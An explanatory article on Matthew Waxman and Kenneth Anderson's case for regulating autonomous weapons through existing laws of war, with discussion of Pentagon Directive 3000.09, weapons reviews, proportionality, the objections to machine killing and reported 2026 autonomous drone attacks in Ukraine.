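# Matthew Waxman on regulating autonomous weapons through the laws of war

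## Matthew Waxman and the start of the debate over a ban

Matthew C. Waxman is an American law professor and former national security official. Between 2012 and 2017, he and Kenneth Anderson, a professor of international law at American University in Washington, published a series of papers on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. They argued that states should regulate these weapons through the laws of war (also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law) rather than ban them by treaty. Human rights groups, led by Human Rights Watch, wanted a ban before armies had the weapons.

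Waxman is the Liviu Librescu Professor of Law at Columbia Law School, which he joined in 2008 after holding senior posts under President George W. Bush. According to Columbia Law School's biography, *Matthew C. Waxman*, he was a National Security Council aide in 2001 and took part in the White House response to the attacks of September 11. In 2005 he was deputy assistant secretary of defense, responsible for detainee affairs according to the Council on Foreign Relations' profile, *Matthew C. Waxman*. In that job he pressed for military detention sites to comply fully with the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners and civilians in war. A year later he was principal deputy director of policy planning at the State Department, and led the US delegation to the UN Human Rights Committee in Geneva. At Columbia he helped set up a programme that brings military lawyers to the school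 for a master's degree. Military lawyers have a large part in the scheme he and Anderson propose, because they would check each new weapon.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Anderson and Waxman took their definition of an autonomous weapon system from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines it as a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a ...". Selecting means deciding which target or group of targets to attack, and engaging means attacking it. The definition was still in use in July 2026, when JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quoted it from US doctrine almost unchanged and applied it to hardware already in the field.

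The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has picked. These weapons can still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer to the target automatically. "Fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if their crews use tactics that make the seeker likely to find only the intended target when it switches on. The label therefore depends partly on how a crew uses the missile.

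Much of the public debate uses different terms, which describe a person as in, on or out of "the loop." A person is in the loop if the weapon needs a human command to select a target and fire, as remotely piloted armed drones did in 2012. A person is on the loop if the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. People are out of the loop if nobody can stop the weapon after activation. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched "in the loop" to the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous," and "on the loop" to what the directive calls a human-supervised autonomous weapon. The Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous, but Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those with people out of the loop and those whose supervisor has so little real chance to intervene that the supervision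 is nominal.

Whether autonomous weapons already existed in 2012 depends on how they are defined. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, their 2013 essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Anderson and Waxman wrote that some did, and named three missile defence systems: the American Patriot and Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome. People switch these systems on and can override them, but defences of this kind select and fire at incoming missiles by themselves, because several fast missiles at once leave people no time to decide. Human Rights Watch held that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. It classed Phalanx and Iron Dome as "automatic", reasoning that they follow a programmed sequence in a structured setting and target munitions, and it left them out of its proposed ban.

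Anderson and Waxman had used nearly the same distinction. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), they defined automation as carrying out precisely programmed actions in a controlled environment, and genuine autonomy as adapting to changing and unpredictable environments. They repeated this in the Hoover essay, a few pages after the Pentagon's definition, though the two definitions classify a system like Iron Dome differently. By 2017 they called such systems highly automated and added only that some people would call them autonomous. The disagreement over the label matters less than it seems, since neither side wanted to get rid of missile defences.

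Landmines raise the opposite difficulty, because a mine kills with no operator in or on the loop and so, on a literal reading, might be the oldest autonomous weapon in service. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, exclude mines because pressure or movement merely triggers them. They read "select" to mean selecting among targets, which takes some form of machine reasoning. The directive also excludes mines. The exclusion matters because the campaign for a ban took the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines as its model, and the British group Article 36 had argued that autonomous weapons were morally equivalent to mines.

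Anderson and Waxman doubted that a sharp definition would hold up in practice, because weapons become automated gradually. They gave the example of a small armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers or infantry in a town. At first it looks for signs of an enemy weapon and alerts a person, who decides whether to shoot. The next version shoots unless the person vetoes the attack. A later one might shoot on its own and request permission only when it expects harm to civilians above some level. The person's role shrinks with each version, and it is hard to say which version is the first autonomous one. Autonomy also depends on the operator, because someone who lacks the time or information to use a veto is effectively out of the loop. They and Human Rights Watch agreed on this last point.

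### The legal terms

Three rules govern attacks with any weapon. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians.

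Before a new weapon reaches its troops, a state can conduct a weapons review to check whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to carry out these reviews. The United States has not joined, but it has long reviewed its weapons. Anderson and Waxman report that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding laser weapons in the 1990s.

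Anderson and Waxman argue that these rules already cover autonomous weapons and that some such weapons could satisfy them, while Human Rights Watch argues that fully autonomous weapons could not satisfy distinction or proportionality.

### The two documents of November 2012

The public debate began with two documents released two days apart. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) announced *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The two organisations called for a treaty and national laws that would absolutely prohibit developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons. They gave legal and moral reasons, including that the machines would lack compassion and that it would be difficult to hold anyone responsible for what the machines did.

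The ban was to be preemptive, agreed before the weapons were in use. Many experts at the time expected full autonomy in 20 to 30 years, and some expected it sooner. Steve Goose, the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, argued that countries would be harder to persuade once they had invested in the technology. The organisation later made clear that a ban on developing the weapons would not apply to all autonomous robotics.

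Directive 3000.09 followed on 21 November over the signature of Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense. It was the first policy any country had announced on such weapons. Its general rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Beneath that rule the department sorted weapons by what people still do, and listed the uses that could go through its ordinary approval procedures:

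| The person's part | Loop term | Directive's term | Uses open to ordinary approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the target or group of targets | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Lethal and non-lethal force |
| Watches and can stop the attack | On the loop | Human-supervised autonomous | Defence of manned bases, ships, vehicles and aircraft against sudden or massed attack, without selecting people as targets |
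| None after activation | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attack, against equipment |

Any other use needed the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon that picks out and kills people without a supervisor would need this approval. Before development, the three officials had to make sure, among other things, that the design left room for human judgment, that there were plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and that lawyers had done a preliminary review. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive all these requirements except the legal review.

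Supporters of a ban disagreed about what the Pentagon had done. Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive as in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, with waivers, although it complained that nobody had defined an "appropriate" level of judgment. Would one operator in charge of a dozen self-firing weapons be enough? Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that also wanted a ban, thought that at first glance the directive looked like "a stony rejection" of the idea. The text fits Gubrud's impression better. The department put no class of autonomous weapon off limits for good; it named the officials who could say yes, and there would be a moratorium only for as long as they said no. (A Department of Defense directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has since replaced the original.)

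Anderson and Waxman later described the two sides as ships passing in the night. The Pentagon wrote rules for engineers and commanders who had weapons to build and test in the near term, and it took for granted that more automation was a legitimate aim. Human Rights Watch objected to that aim, and its case rested largely on a prediction about what machines would never be able to do. That prediction was of little use to someone testing a missile defence, and evidence that a given system worked safely in 2012 could not disprove it.

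### What Anderson and Waxman published

Anderson and Waxman had taken their position before either document appeared. Their draft of *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* is dated 5 April 2012, and the journal *Policy Review* published the article that December. In it they argued that lethal autonomous machines were inevitable but would arrive gradually, and that treaties prohibiting them were unworkable and ethically questionable. They also urged the US government to be less secretive so that it could help shape international expectations before others set them. On 26 November, a week after *Losing Humanity* came out, they published a critique of it on the national security blog *Lawfare*, according to CNAS's bibliography, *The Ethical Autonomy Project*.

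The Hoover essay of April 2013, subtitled *Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can*, is the fullest early statement of the argument. It expands the *Policy Review* article, adopts the directive's definition and replies to four general objections to autonomy in weapons. As the alternative to a treaty, it proposes that shared standards develop slowly, starting with national weapons reviews and spreading through talks between states. In the same month, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a coalition of civil society groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated.

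Anderson and Waxman made their case to general readers in two short pieces that autumn. In The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, published on 17 October 2013, they called a preemptive ban "unnecessary and dangerous". They argued that the states most inclined to abuse the weapons would ignore a ban and gain an advantage, while everyone else gave up research that might make attacks less deadly to civilians. By then they also had support from the British government, which had answered calls for a ban by declaring that existing law was a strong framework. Anderson and Waxman (2013) announced the second piece on 4 November in *Killer Robots and the Laws of War in Monday's Wall Street Journal*. Its subtitle included the humanitarian claim, stating that autonomous weapons "Are Coming and Can Save Lives".

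Anderson and Waxman wrote the next paper with Daniel Reisner, whom they introduced in *Readings* (Anderson and Waxman 2014) as a good friend and a former head of the Israel Defense Forces' International Law Department. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman 2014) is the most practical of the works. The three recommended weapons reviews tailored to these systems and the places where armies would use them. They also wanted the reviewing lawyers to work with designers, manufacturers and military users at every stage of design and testing, and they addressed the problem of turning legal standards into reliability figures that an engineer can measure.

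The 2017 Oxford Handbook chapter surveys the whole debate, though Anderson and Waxman are open about their side in it. Its main addition is a criticism of "meaningful human control", a proposed requirement that people keep real control over each use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition, and Anderson and Waxman thought that governments would accept it while meaning incompatible things by it. They preferred rules that are neutral between human and machine, based only on which does less harm. They also allowed that good regulation might well need a treaty eventually, provided that states first had a long period to work out common standards.

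All of these works are co-written, and nothing in them separates Waxman's opinions from those of his co-authors. Waxman did write Lawfare's *A Policy Paper on Autonomous Weapon Systems* alone, but it announces the Hoover essay and consists almost entirely of quotations from it. The Handbook chapter is somewhat older than its publication date. Its authors last consulted their online sources in November 2015, and the latest diplomatic meeting they mention took place that spring. No later statement by Waxman on autonomous weapons was located, so there is no basis for guessing his views in 2026.

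## How Waxman would regulate autonomous weapons under existing law

Whether a weapon is illegal in itself is a separate question from whether a particular attack with it is illegal. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, illustrated the difference with a rifle, which is a lawful weapon, though a soldier who shoots a civilian with it breaks the law. Biological weapons are unlawful per se, meaning that any use of them is illegal, even against enemy troops. Schmitt, who then chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, criticized Human Rights Watch for conflating the two questions.

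Anderson and Waxman build their legal case on the same distinction between a weapon that is illegal in itself and an illegal use of a weapon. If autonomous weapons were illegal in themselves, there would be nothing to regulate. Otherwise, the legal question is where and how an army may use each one, and existing law already has rules for that.

### Whether the weapon itself is illegal

The laws of war prohibit weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can aim them at a specific target, so they are as likely to hit civilians as combatants. In their 2013 essay, Anderson and Waxman mistakenly cite Article 54(b)(4) of Additional Protocol I for this rule. Schmitt cites the correct article, 51(4)(b). He also treats the rule as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the protocol, such as the United States.

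Very few weapons fail this test, because reviewers judge a weapon by the use its designers intended, and almost any weapon can be misused. Schmitt's example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired at cities in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Those attacks were unlawful because the missiles were too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city. But the missile itself was legal, because Iraq could have fired it at troops in open desert, and some Scuds did hit very large military bases.

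Anderson and Waxman apply the same reasoning to a machine that picks its own targets. If its information is reliable enough to direct it at a lawful target, it can be aimed, and it makes no legal difference that software does the aiming. Schmitt goes further, arguing that even a system that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may be a lawful weapon if its makers intend it for places without civilians and its range, its programming or a time limit keeps it there. A system that could not tell them apart but was meant for use in towns would be illegal per se.

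The outcome of a review therefore depends heavily on the weapon's declared purpose. A manufacturer could get a crude system through review by describing it as a desert weapon, and after that only the rules on use would keep it out of a town. The history of the Scud gives reason to doubt that those rules would be enough.

The rule against unnecessary suffering protects combatants. It forbids weapons such as shells filled with glass fragments, which would not show up on an X-ray of the wound. Autonomy has little bearing on the rule, because it concerns what a weapon does to a body, not who or what decided to fire. An autonomous aircraft that carried such shells would be illegal because of the shells.

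In 2014 Anderson and colleagues added a rule that the earlier essay had left out, which prohibits weapons whose harmful effects nobody can control. The standard example is a biological agent. They anticipated the objection that a machine with probabilistic programming is uncontrolled by definition, since nobody can predict its every decision. They answered in a footnote that the rule concerns uncontrollable effects, not uncontrolled weapons. This is a sound reading of the rule, but it is less convincing for a system that chooses targets unpredictably, because where its strikes land is surely one of its effects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worries about this as states build more complex AI into autonomous weapons, though a concern about predictability is far from enough to show that a weapon is illegal per se.

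So autonomy alone breaks none of the three rules, but the authors require that the machine be able to strike specific targets on the same legal terms as a human soldier. Testing would have to establish whether a given machine can do that. Valentin Jeutner of Lund University reached a similar position in a handbook chapter, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026). He argues that existing law already regulates these weapons comprehensively, but that this does not settle whether states need stricter rules.

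### Whether a particular use is illegal

Once a weapon has passed those tests, each attack must still satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions. Anderson and Waxman think that whether an attack does so nearly always depends on the setting. They expect some sensors and algorithms to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones well and others badly, and they expect the same system to be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Autonomous aircraft fighting each other over the open ocean would need little ability to recognise civilians, because hardly any would be there. Infantry combat in a city would require much more of that ability, because many civilians could be nearby.

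An example with invented figures, not Anderson and Waxman's, shows how much the setting matters. Suppose a system attacks 95% of the military objects it encounters and wrongly attacks 2% of the civilian ones.

| | Open sea | City |
|---|---|---|
| Military objects present | 50 | 50 |
| Civilian objects present | 2 | 950 |
| Correct engagements | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Wrong engagements | 0.04 | 19 |
| Share of attacks that hit civilian objects | under 0.1% | about 29% |

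Both columns describe the same machine. If there are *M* military and *C* civilian objects, and the system attacks them at rates *h* and *f*, the share of its attacks that fall on civilian objects is *fC* / (*hM* + *fC*). The city has 475 times as many civilian objects as the patch of sea. To keep that share as low as it is at sea, the system's error rate would have to drop from 2% to about 0.004%, or one civilian object in roughly 24,000. The system would probably do worse in the city than these figures show, because a crowded street would raise its error rate.

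No legal rule sets an acceptable percentage, so the figures alone cannot prove the city attack illegal, but it is hard to see how a reasonable commander could order it. An attacker must also treat a person as a civilian if there is enough doubt about that person's status to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Schmitt sees a difficulty here because programmers would have to turn a reasonable human's hesitation into a number.

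Proportionality is harder still. Expected civilian harm and expected military advantage are, as Anderson and Waxman put it, "apples and oranges", and nobody has a formula that settles particular cases. Some military lawyers reason from earlier attacks that resemble the one in hand. American targeting officers have used software to estimate likely civilian harm, but they still had to weigh that harm against the military advantage themselves. For a machine to do the whole job, programmers would have to give values to targets, buildings and categories of people, estimate probabilities from a great many facts about the scene, and decide how confident the machine must be before it fires. In 2013 Anderson and Waxman thought engineers were a long way from this for populated areas, even in concept. (Human Rights Watch thinks machines will never manage it.)

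### Hard rules in place of judgment

Anderson and Waxman get around the problem by not requiring the machine to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. They expected responsible states to program early systems with "hard rules". A weapon might be unable to fire, or need a person's permission to fire, if it detects any human being within a set distance of the target. If nobody is near the target, there is little civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. The programmer then has to choose a distance and give the weapon a way to detect people, but doesn't have to decide how much a life is worth compared with a target such as a radar station.

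A weapon bound by the rule would do much less than the law permits. It would hold its fire against a valuable target if one enemy soldier stood beside it, and it would be useless against infantry. Anderson and Waxman accept these limits. They argue that some clearly lawful autonomous weapons can enter service before anyone solves the hardest problems.

The rule also leaves some problems unsolved. The system must still recognise a military object and detect people who are indoors or under cover. Damage to civilian property also counts in proportionality, even if the owners are away. An enemy who learned of the radius could protect a launcher by posting someone next to it, which would give the other side a reason to relax the rule. The state that programs the system chooses the rule and can change it later. Anderson and Waxman's most practical proposal depends on states keeping such limits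 tight, but the ICRC (2026) reported a recent trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, armies may use autonomous weapons.

### Precautions and the commander

The 2013 essay mentions precautions in attack only in passing. A year later Anderson, Reisner and Waxman discussed them at length and argued that the duty to take them falls mostly on people. Commanders choose the weapon, study the area and write the rules of engagement before anything is launched, and they are legally judged on the information they had at the time, not on hindsight. A soldier carrying out one part of a large operation often knows little about the rest of it. In principle, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman would hold a machine in the same position to the same standard, although it might have to break off an attack if circumstances changed.

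This makes an autonomous weapon less legally novel, because a person still decides to send it to a particular place with particular settings. The authors conceded that precautions might eventually be the hardest of the three rules to follow for a machine that operates alone among civilians, but they thought such independence was a long way off, "if not entirely fanciful".

The argument relies on commanders having time to plan. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey described how AI tools that propose and rank targets have reduced that time. US forces used such tools to help strike more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. The tools are not autonomous weapons, since people approve the strikes. But they speed up the planning stage, where Anderson and colleagues expect people to exercise judgment, and Shoker and Dorsey argue that the pace can overwhelm people's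 ability to verify targets and take precautions.

### The programme for building norms

Anderson and Waxman want lawyers involved from the start of research and development. They argue that once engineers have fixed a design and a government has paid for it, a legal review tends to become a justification of what already exists.

They directed most of their proposals at the United States. They said it should work out its own principles, publish them, and explain from time to time the legal reasoning behind its decisions to develop or field these weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 directive was a start. They also wanted the United States to share test results with its military allies, so that they arrive at common standards, and to encourage talks among engineers and lawyers as well as diplomats. They thought outside groups should press governments to reveal how they conduct reviews.

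Anderson and Waxman pointed to the Tallinn Manual on cyber warfare as a model for guidance that reaches beyond allies. A NATO-backed research centre had commissioned legal experts to set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, for states to consider. Anderson and Waxman thought a similar group could either produce broad agreement on autonomous weapons or expose the real disagreements. More speculatively, they suggested that American standards might one day become the basis for shared export controls.

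The aim is to build norms, meaning widely held expectations about proper conduct, whether or not they are legally binding. They worried that somebody, perhaps in China or Russia, would probably build and sell a weapon for city fighting that shoots at whatever is shooting and takes no account of civilians nearby. "Autonomous and unlawful is easy," they wrote, while a lawful system for the same streets is hard to build. Shared norms would make it politically harder to sell or use the unlawful kind.

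With Reisner, they organised these ideas in 2014 into three tiers, to advance in parallel. The top tier is an international instrument, which they thought states would probably need eventually. They had been less favourable to international agreement in the 2013 essay, which called ambitions for a treaty misguided. At a minimum, the instrument would confirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, that such weapons are not inherently illegal and that states must review them. It could also specify what commanders must know before using one, or set design rules such as a human override, a way for the weapon to neutralise itself, or a minimum standard for sensors. They did not insist on a treaty, and thought that a manual like Tallinn's, but with more government participation and endorsement, might suit the subject especially well. In either form, they thought, it should mostly record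 what states had already come to do.

The middle tier is national rules on the same subjects. Governments would keep many of the details secret but publish their general policies. The bottom tier brings in the defence industry and the armed forces, because they know what the technology can do and how soldiers will use it. Lawyers would work with both groups on standards, which would have to be "testable, quantifiable, measurable, and reasonable", a phrase the authors borrowed from a Pentagon advisory board. The 2% error rate in the example above is one such standard. The authors do not suggest which error rate the law would tolerate in which setting, although an engineer would want to know that first.

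Anderson and Waxman acknowledged that secrecy is the main obstacle. Defence officials in any major power would prefer to say little or nothing, for fear that rivals would learn what a system can do or copy it. The two admitted that their proposal "risks papering over enormous practical and policy difficulties". They also accepted that people might reasonably doubt whether anyone can publicly discuss proportionality in a system whose decisions are hidden in code.

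In reply, they repeat their 2012 advice that the United States should be less secretive so that others do not set the standard first. They add that where it cannot publish test results, it should publish its procedures, including the standards and metrics it uses to judge a system. This is a sensible compromise, but outsiders would know only how the Pentagon tests a weapon and would have to take its word for the result.

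### How well weapons reviews work

Waxman's whole scheme depends on weapons reviews, which are required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, put the number known to conduct reviews at fewer than 20, which suggests that many parties ignore the obligation. That figure comes from a 2019 article, and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI has given the same estimate. The true number could be higher, because a state may review its weapons without telling anyone. Boulanin and Verbruggen's (2017) *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* uses governments' own answers to a questionnaire to describe the procedures of nine countries: the United States, New Zealand and seven in Europe, including Britain and Germany. It does not cover China or Russia,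 where Anderson and Waxman thought an unlawful system might come from.

American support for a legal duty to review weapons is weaker than Anderson and Waxman supposed in 2013, when they wrote that the United States very likely accepted the requirement as customary law. With Reisner, they wrote more cautiously that neither the United States nor Israel seemed to have taken an official view. Buchan quotes a later American statement that the country "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", and reports that the Pentagon conducts its reviews as a matter of policy. The country that was supposed to lead by example therefore treats Article 36 reviews as voluntary. Israel calls reviews the best instrument for keeping weapons lawful, but does not call them an obligation. Buchan argues that both countries still have a narrower duty to check weapons before fielding them, because the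 Geneva Conventions require them to "ensure respect" for the laws of war.

Buchan found that most reviews still take place in secret, which breeds doubt about how rigorous they are, or whether some states conduct them at all. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, pointed out that states need not show their reviews to anyone, that no international body oversees them and that there are no agreed standards for conducting one. According to the ICRC, parties to the protocol can ask each other about their procedures.

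States have moved somewhat in the direction Anderson and Waxman hoped for. Australia published a guide to its legal reviews in 2024 and has convened a series of expert meetings on autonomous weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) records that government experts at the third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, described how their countries review these systems. Participation is voluntary, and the officials were there to share practices, not verdicts on particular weapons. Buchan notes that a state buying a weapon must conduct its own review, so an ally's approval is not enough, though cooperation among allies can inform the review.

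Even with full access, a reviewer may not be able to test a learning system adequately. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman recognised in 2014 that there were no standard methods for testing autonomous weapons. The missile defences they cited as existing examples are easier to test. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems generally run on simple, rule-based software, and a reviewer can check rules. With modern AI, Buchan writes, developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". Buchan adds that a system trained on incomplete data may act unpredictably in an unfamiliar place, and that an enemy may deceive it, for example by altering a school bus so that it registers as a military transport.

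Buchan's remedy is conditional approval, which fits Anderson and Waxman's approach well. For example, an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun might identify targets accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but do much worse at high speed in bad conditions. The reviewer can approve it with limits on its use, and the army can write those limits into its operating procedures. If the technical experts cannot show that a system is predictable enough for any workable set of limits, the reviewer should refuse it.

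Conditions are harder to write for a system that keeps learning in service, because the version the reviewer approved may no longer exist. Australia intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their working lives. Buchan considers this unnecessary and would require a new review only after a material change, such as when software that defended a state's own networks gains the ability to attack an enemy's. This rule works when engineers install an upgrade, but it is much less clear when a system's behaviour drifts a little with each mission, because somebody has to notice that the drift has become material. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on reviews of cyber weapons, which also evolve, for guidance on when to review a learning tool again. For systems that keep learning, Australia's approach seems safer, though it requires far more testing and staff.

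Testing methods have improved since 2014, at least on paper. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examined the rules the Pentagon applies when it buys software. Supplementary guidance from its AI office now covers AI-specific performance measures and the conditions under which a system works reliably. The core testing rules are less specific about these matters, including how to judge a system whose results vary between runs or whose surroundings change. A programme that followed only the core rules could miss the questions that matter most for a weapon that learns.

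The shortage of staff may be more immediate. Shoker and Dorsey report that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works to reduce harm to civilians, shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. During the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a second "ruthless review" of the military's legal corps. Anderson and Waxman's scheme would depend on those lawyers.

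## The case that machines should not decide to kill, and the replies

A weapon can pass every legal test and still be wrong to build. In their 2013 essay, Anderson and Waxman answered four objections to autonomy as such: machines will never be able to follow the laws of war, killing by machine is wrong in itself, it leaves nobody to hold accountable, and weapons that make war safer also make it more likely. Better regulation would not satisfy anyone who accepts one of these objections, so all four appear in calls for a ban.

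### Whether machines could follow the laws of war

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons "would appear to be incapable" of following distinction and proportionality. Sceptics such as the British roboticist Noel Sharkey doubt that software can supply the judgment these rules require. Human Rights Watch added that machines lack the compassion that sometimes leads soldiers to spare people whom the law allows them to shoot. A dictator's troops may also refuse to fire on their own population, but robots would not.

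The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a narrower argument that is harder to dismiss. It argues that complying with the laws of war is especially difficult when the targets are people, because their status can change rapidly before a strike. Soldiers gain protection the moment they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could endanger such soldiers and violate the prohibition of "no quarter", which forbids an army to refuse surrenders.

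Anderson and Waxman reply that nobody has grounds to predict that machines will never meet the required standard, since the field is only a couple of decades old. They grant that machines may never meet it, but they don't want to rule out machines that misidentify fewer targets, estimate civilian harm better or use less force. Soldiers make mistakes too, often out of fear, panic or a wish for revenge. Anderson and Waxman regard compassion as a means of protecting people in war, so they would consider a machine that protects people better without it an improvement.

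This is a good answer to claims about what machines will never be able to do, but a weaker one to the ICRC, whose worry about surrendering soldiers does not depend on predicting the distant future. It also assumes an army that wants to obey the law. A machine carries out an unlawful program as reliably as a lawful one, and taking emotion out of combat removes mercy as well as revenge.

Their example of how speed can make attacks more precise does not help much either. They write that in Libya in 2011, NATO's manned aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit moving vehicles accurately in towns full of civilians, so the alliance asked the United States for drones. But people piloted those drones remotely, so the example shows the value of an aircraft that can wait while a person still chooses the target.

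Nobody seems to have published figures that would settle the matter, such as civilian deaths per military target destroyed, for autonomous and piloted weapons in similar settings. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) states that new military technologies, including AI, often increase risks instead of making battlefields safer for civilians. That judgment covers far more than autonomous weapons. Some experts argue the opposite, that future weapons should be required to have AI, because an ordinary shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. They may be right about shells, but the more useful comparison is between an autonomous drone and the same drone with a pilot.

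### Two attacks in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. Kramer (2026) reported the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, drawing on interviews with drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The drones that Russia was testing in the city carried a commercial Nvidia minicomputer and had no antennas, so no pilot could have steered them. The computer's contents were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the kinds of target it was trained to recognise.

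People picked the gas station, but once the drone was close, it picked the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank. People were out of the loop, since nobody could call the drone off. Under the Pentagon's definitions, though, the drone might be semi-autonomous, because the tanks at that gas station might count as a specific group of targets that a person had picked.

The deaths are poor evidence about whether software can tell civilians from soldiers, because the drone hit a wall on its way to its target. According to local air defence officials, Russia was aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the gas station was not a lawful target, the fault began with the people who chose it. A pilot might have cleared the wall, or seen Bubynets running and turned away, or done neither. But Kramer reports nothing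 to suggest that the drone was checking for people near the tanks, so it resembles the crude system that Anderson and Waxman expected somebody to build.

The attack near Bakhmut happened around mid-2024 but became public only in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a fully autonomous "Terminator Mode". Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The drones killed at least two Russian soldiers.

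The evidence here is thinner because it rests largely on the word of someone in the drone business, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the test as unconfirmed in August. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, these drones were under less human control than the one in Zaporizhzhia, because people chose only an area and the software selected whom to kill inside it. Choosing an area without civilians would remove most of the difficulty with distinction. But a soldier trying to surrender there could still be killed, and "everything will be dead" suggests that the system does not check for surrender.

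### Whether killing by machine is wrong in itself

Many opponents would object to a machine deciding to kill even if it killed only people whom a conscientious soldier would also have killed. Anderson and Waxman credit the fullest version of this objection to the American ethicist Wendell Wallach, who holds that only a being with a conscience and the faculty of moral judgment may decide to kill. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that the rights to life and due process create a duty not to delegate the decision to machines. In his view, a person has to judge in each case whether lethal force is legitimate.

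The argument has gained prominent support. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog in August, argued that people must keep meaningful control whenever a weapon picks out and attacks a person. Drawing on humanitarian work in the Global South, it also warned that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build or resist it. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the same blog on 3 December, called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, on the principle stated in its title.

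Anderson and Waxman admit that this objection is hard to address because it rests on a moral principle that one either accepts or does not, and they do not accept it. They think morality depends on whether something behaves consistently to a required standard, and that the "package" it comes in, human or machine, matters much less. They add that people will come to trust machines with other life-and-death tasks, such as driving and surgery, and may then think it wrong to keep them out of war. They also ask at what point a weapon becomes too autonomous to allow, given that weapons become autonomous in small steps.

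These additions do not refute the principle. The first is a prediction about what people will come to believe, and those people could be wrong. Driving is also an odd comparison, because a self-driving car that kills someone has failed at its task, while a weapon that kills someone has usually succeeded. The point about small steps shows that the boundary is blurred, but the difference between a child and an adult is real even though no exact day separates them.

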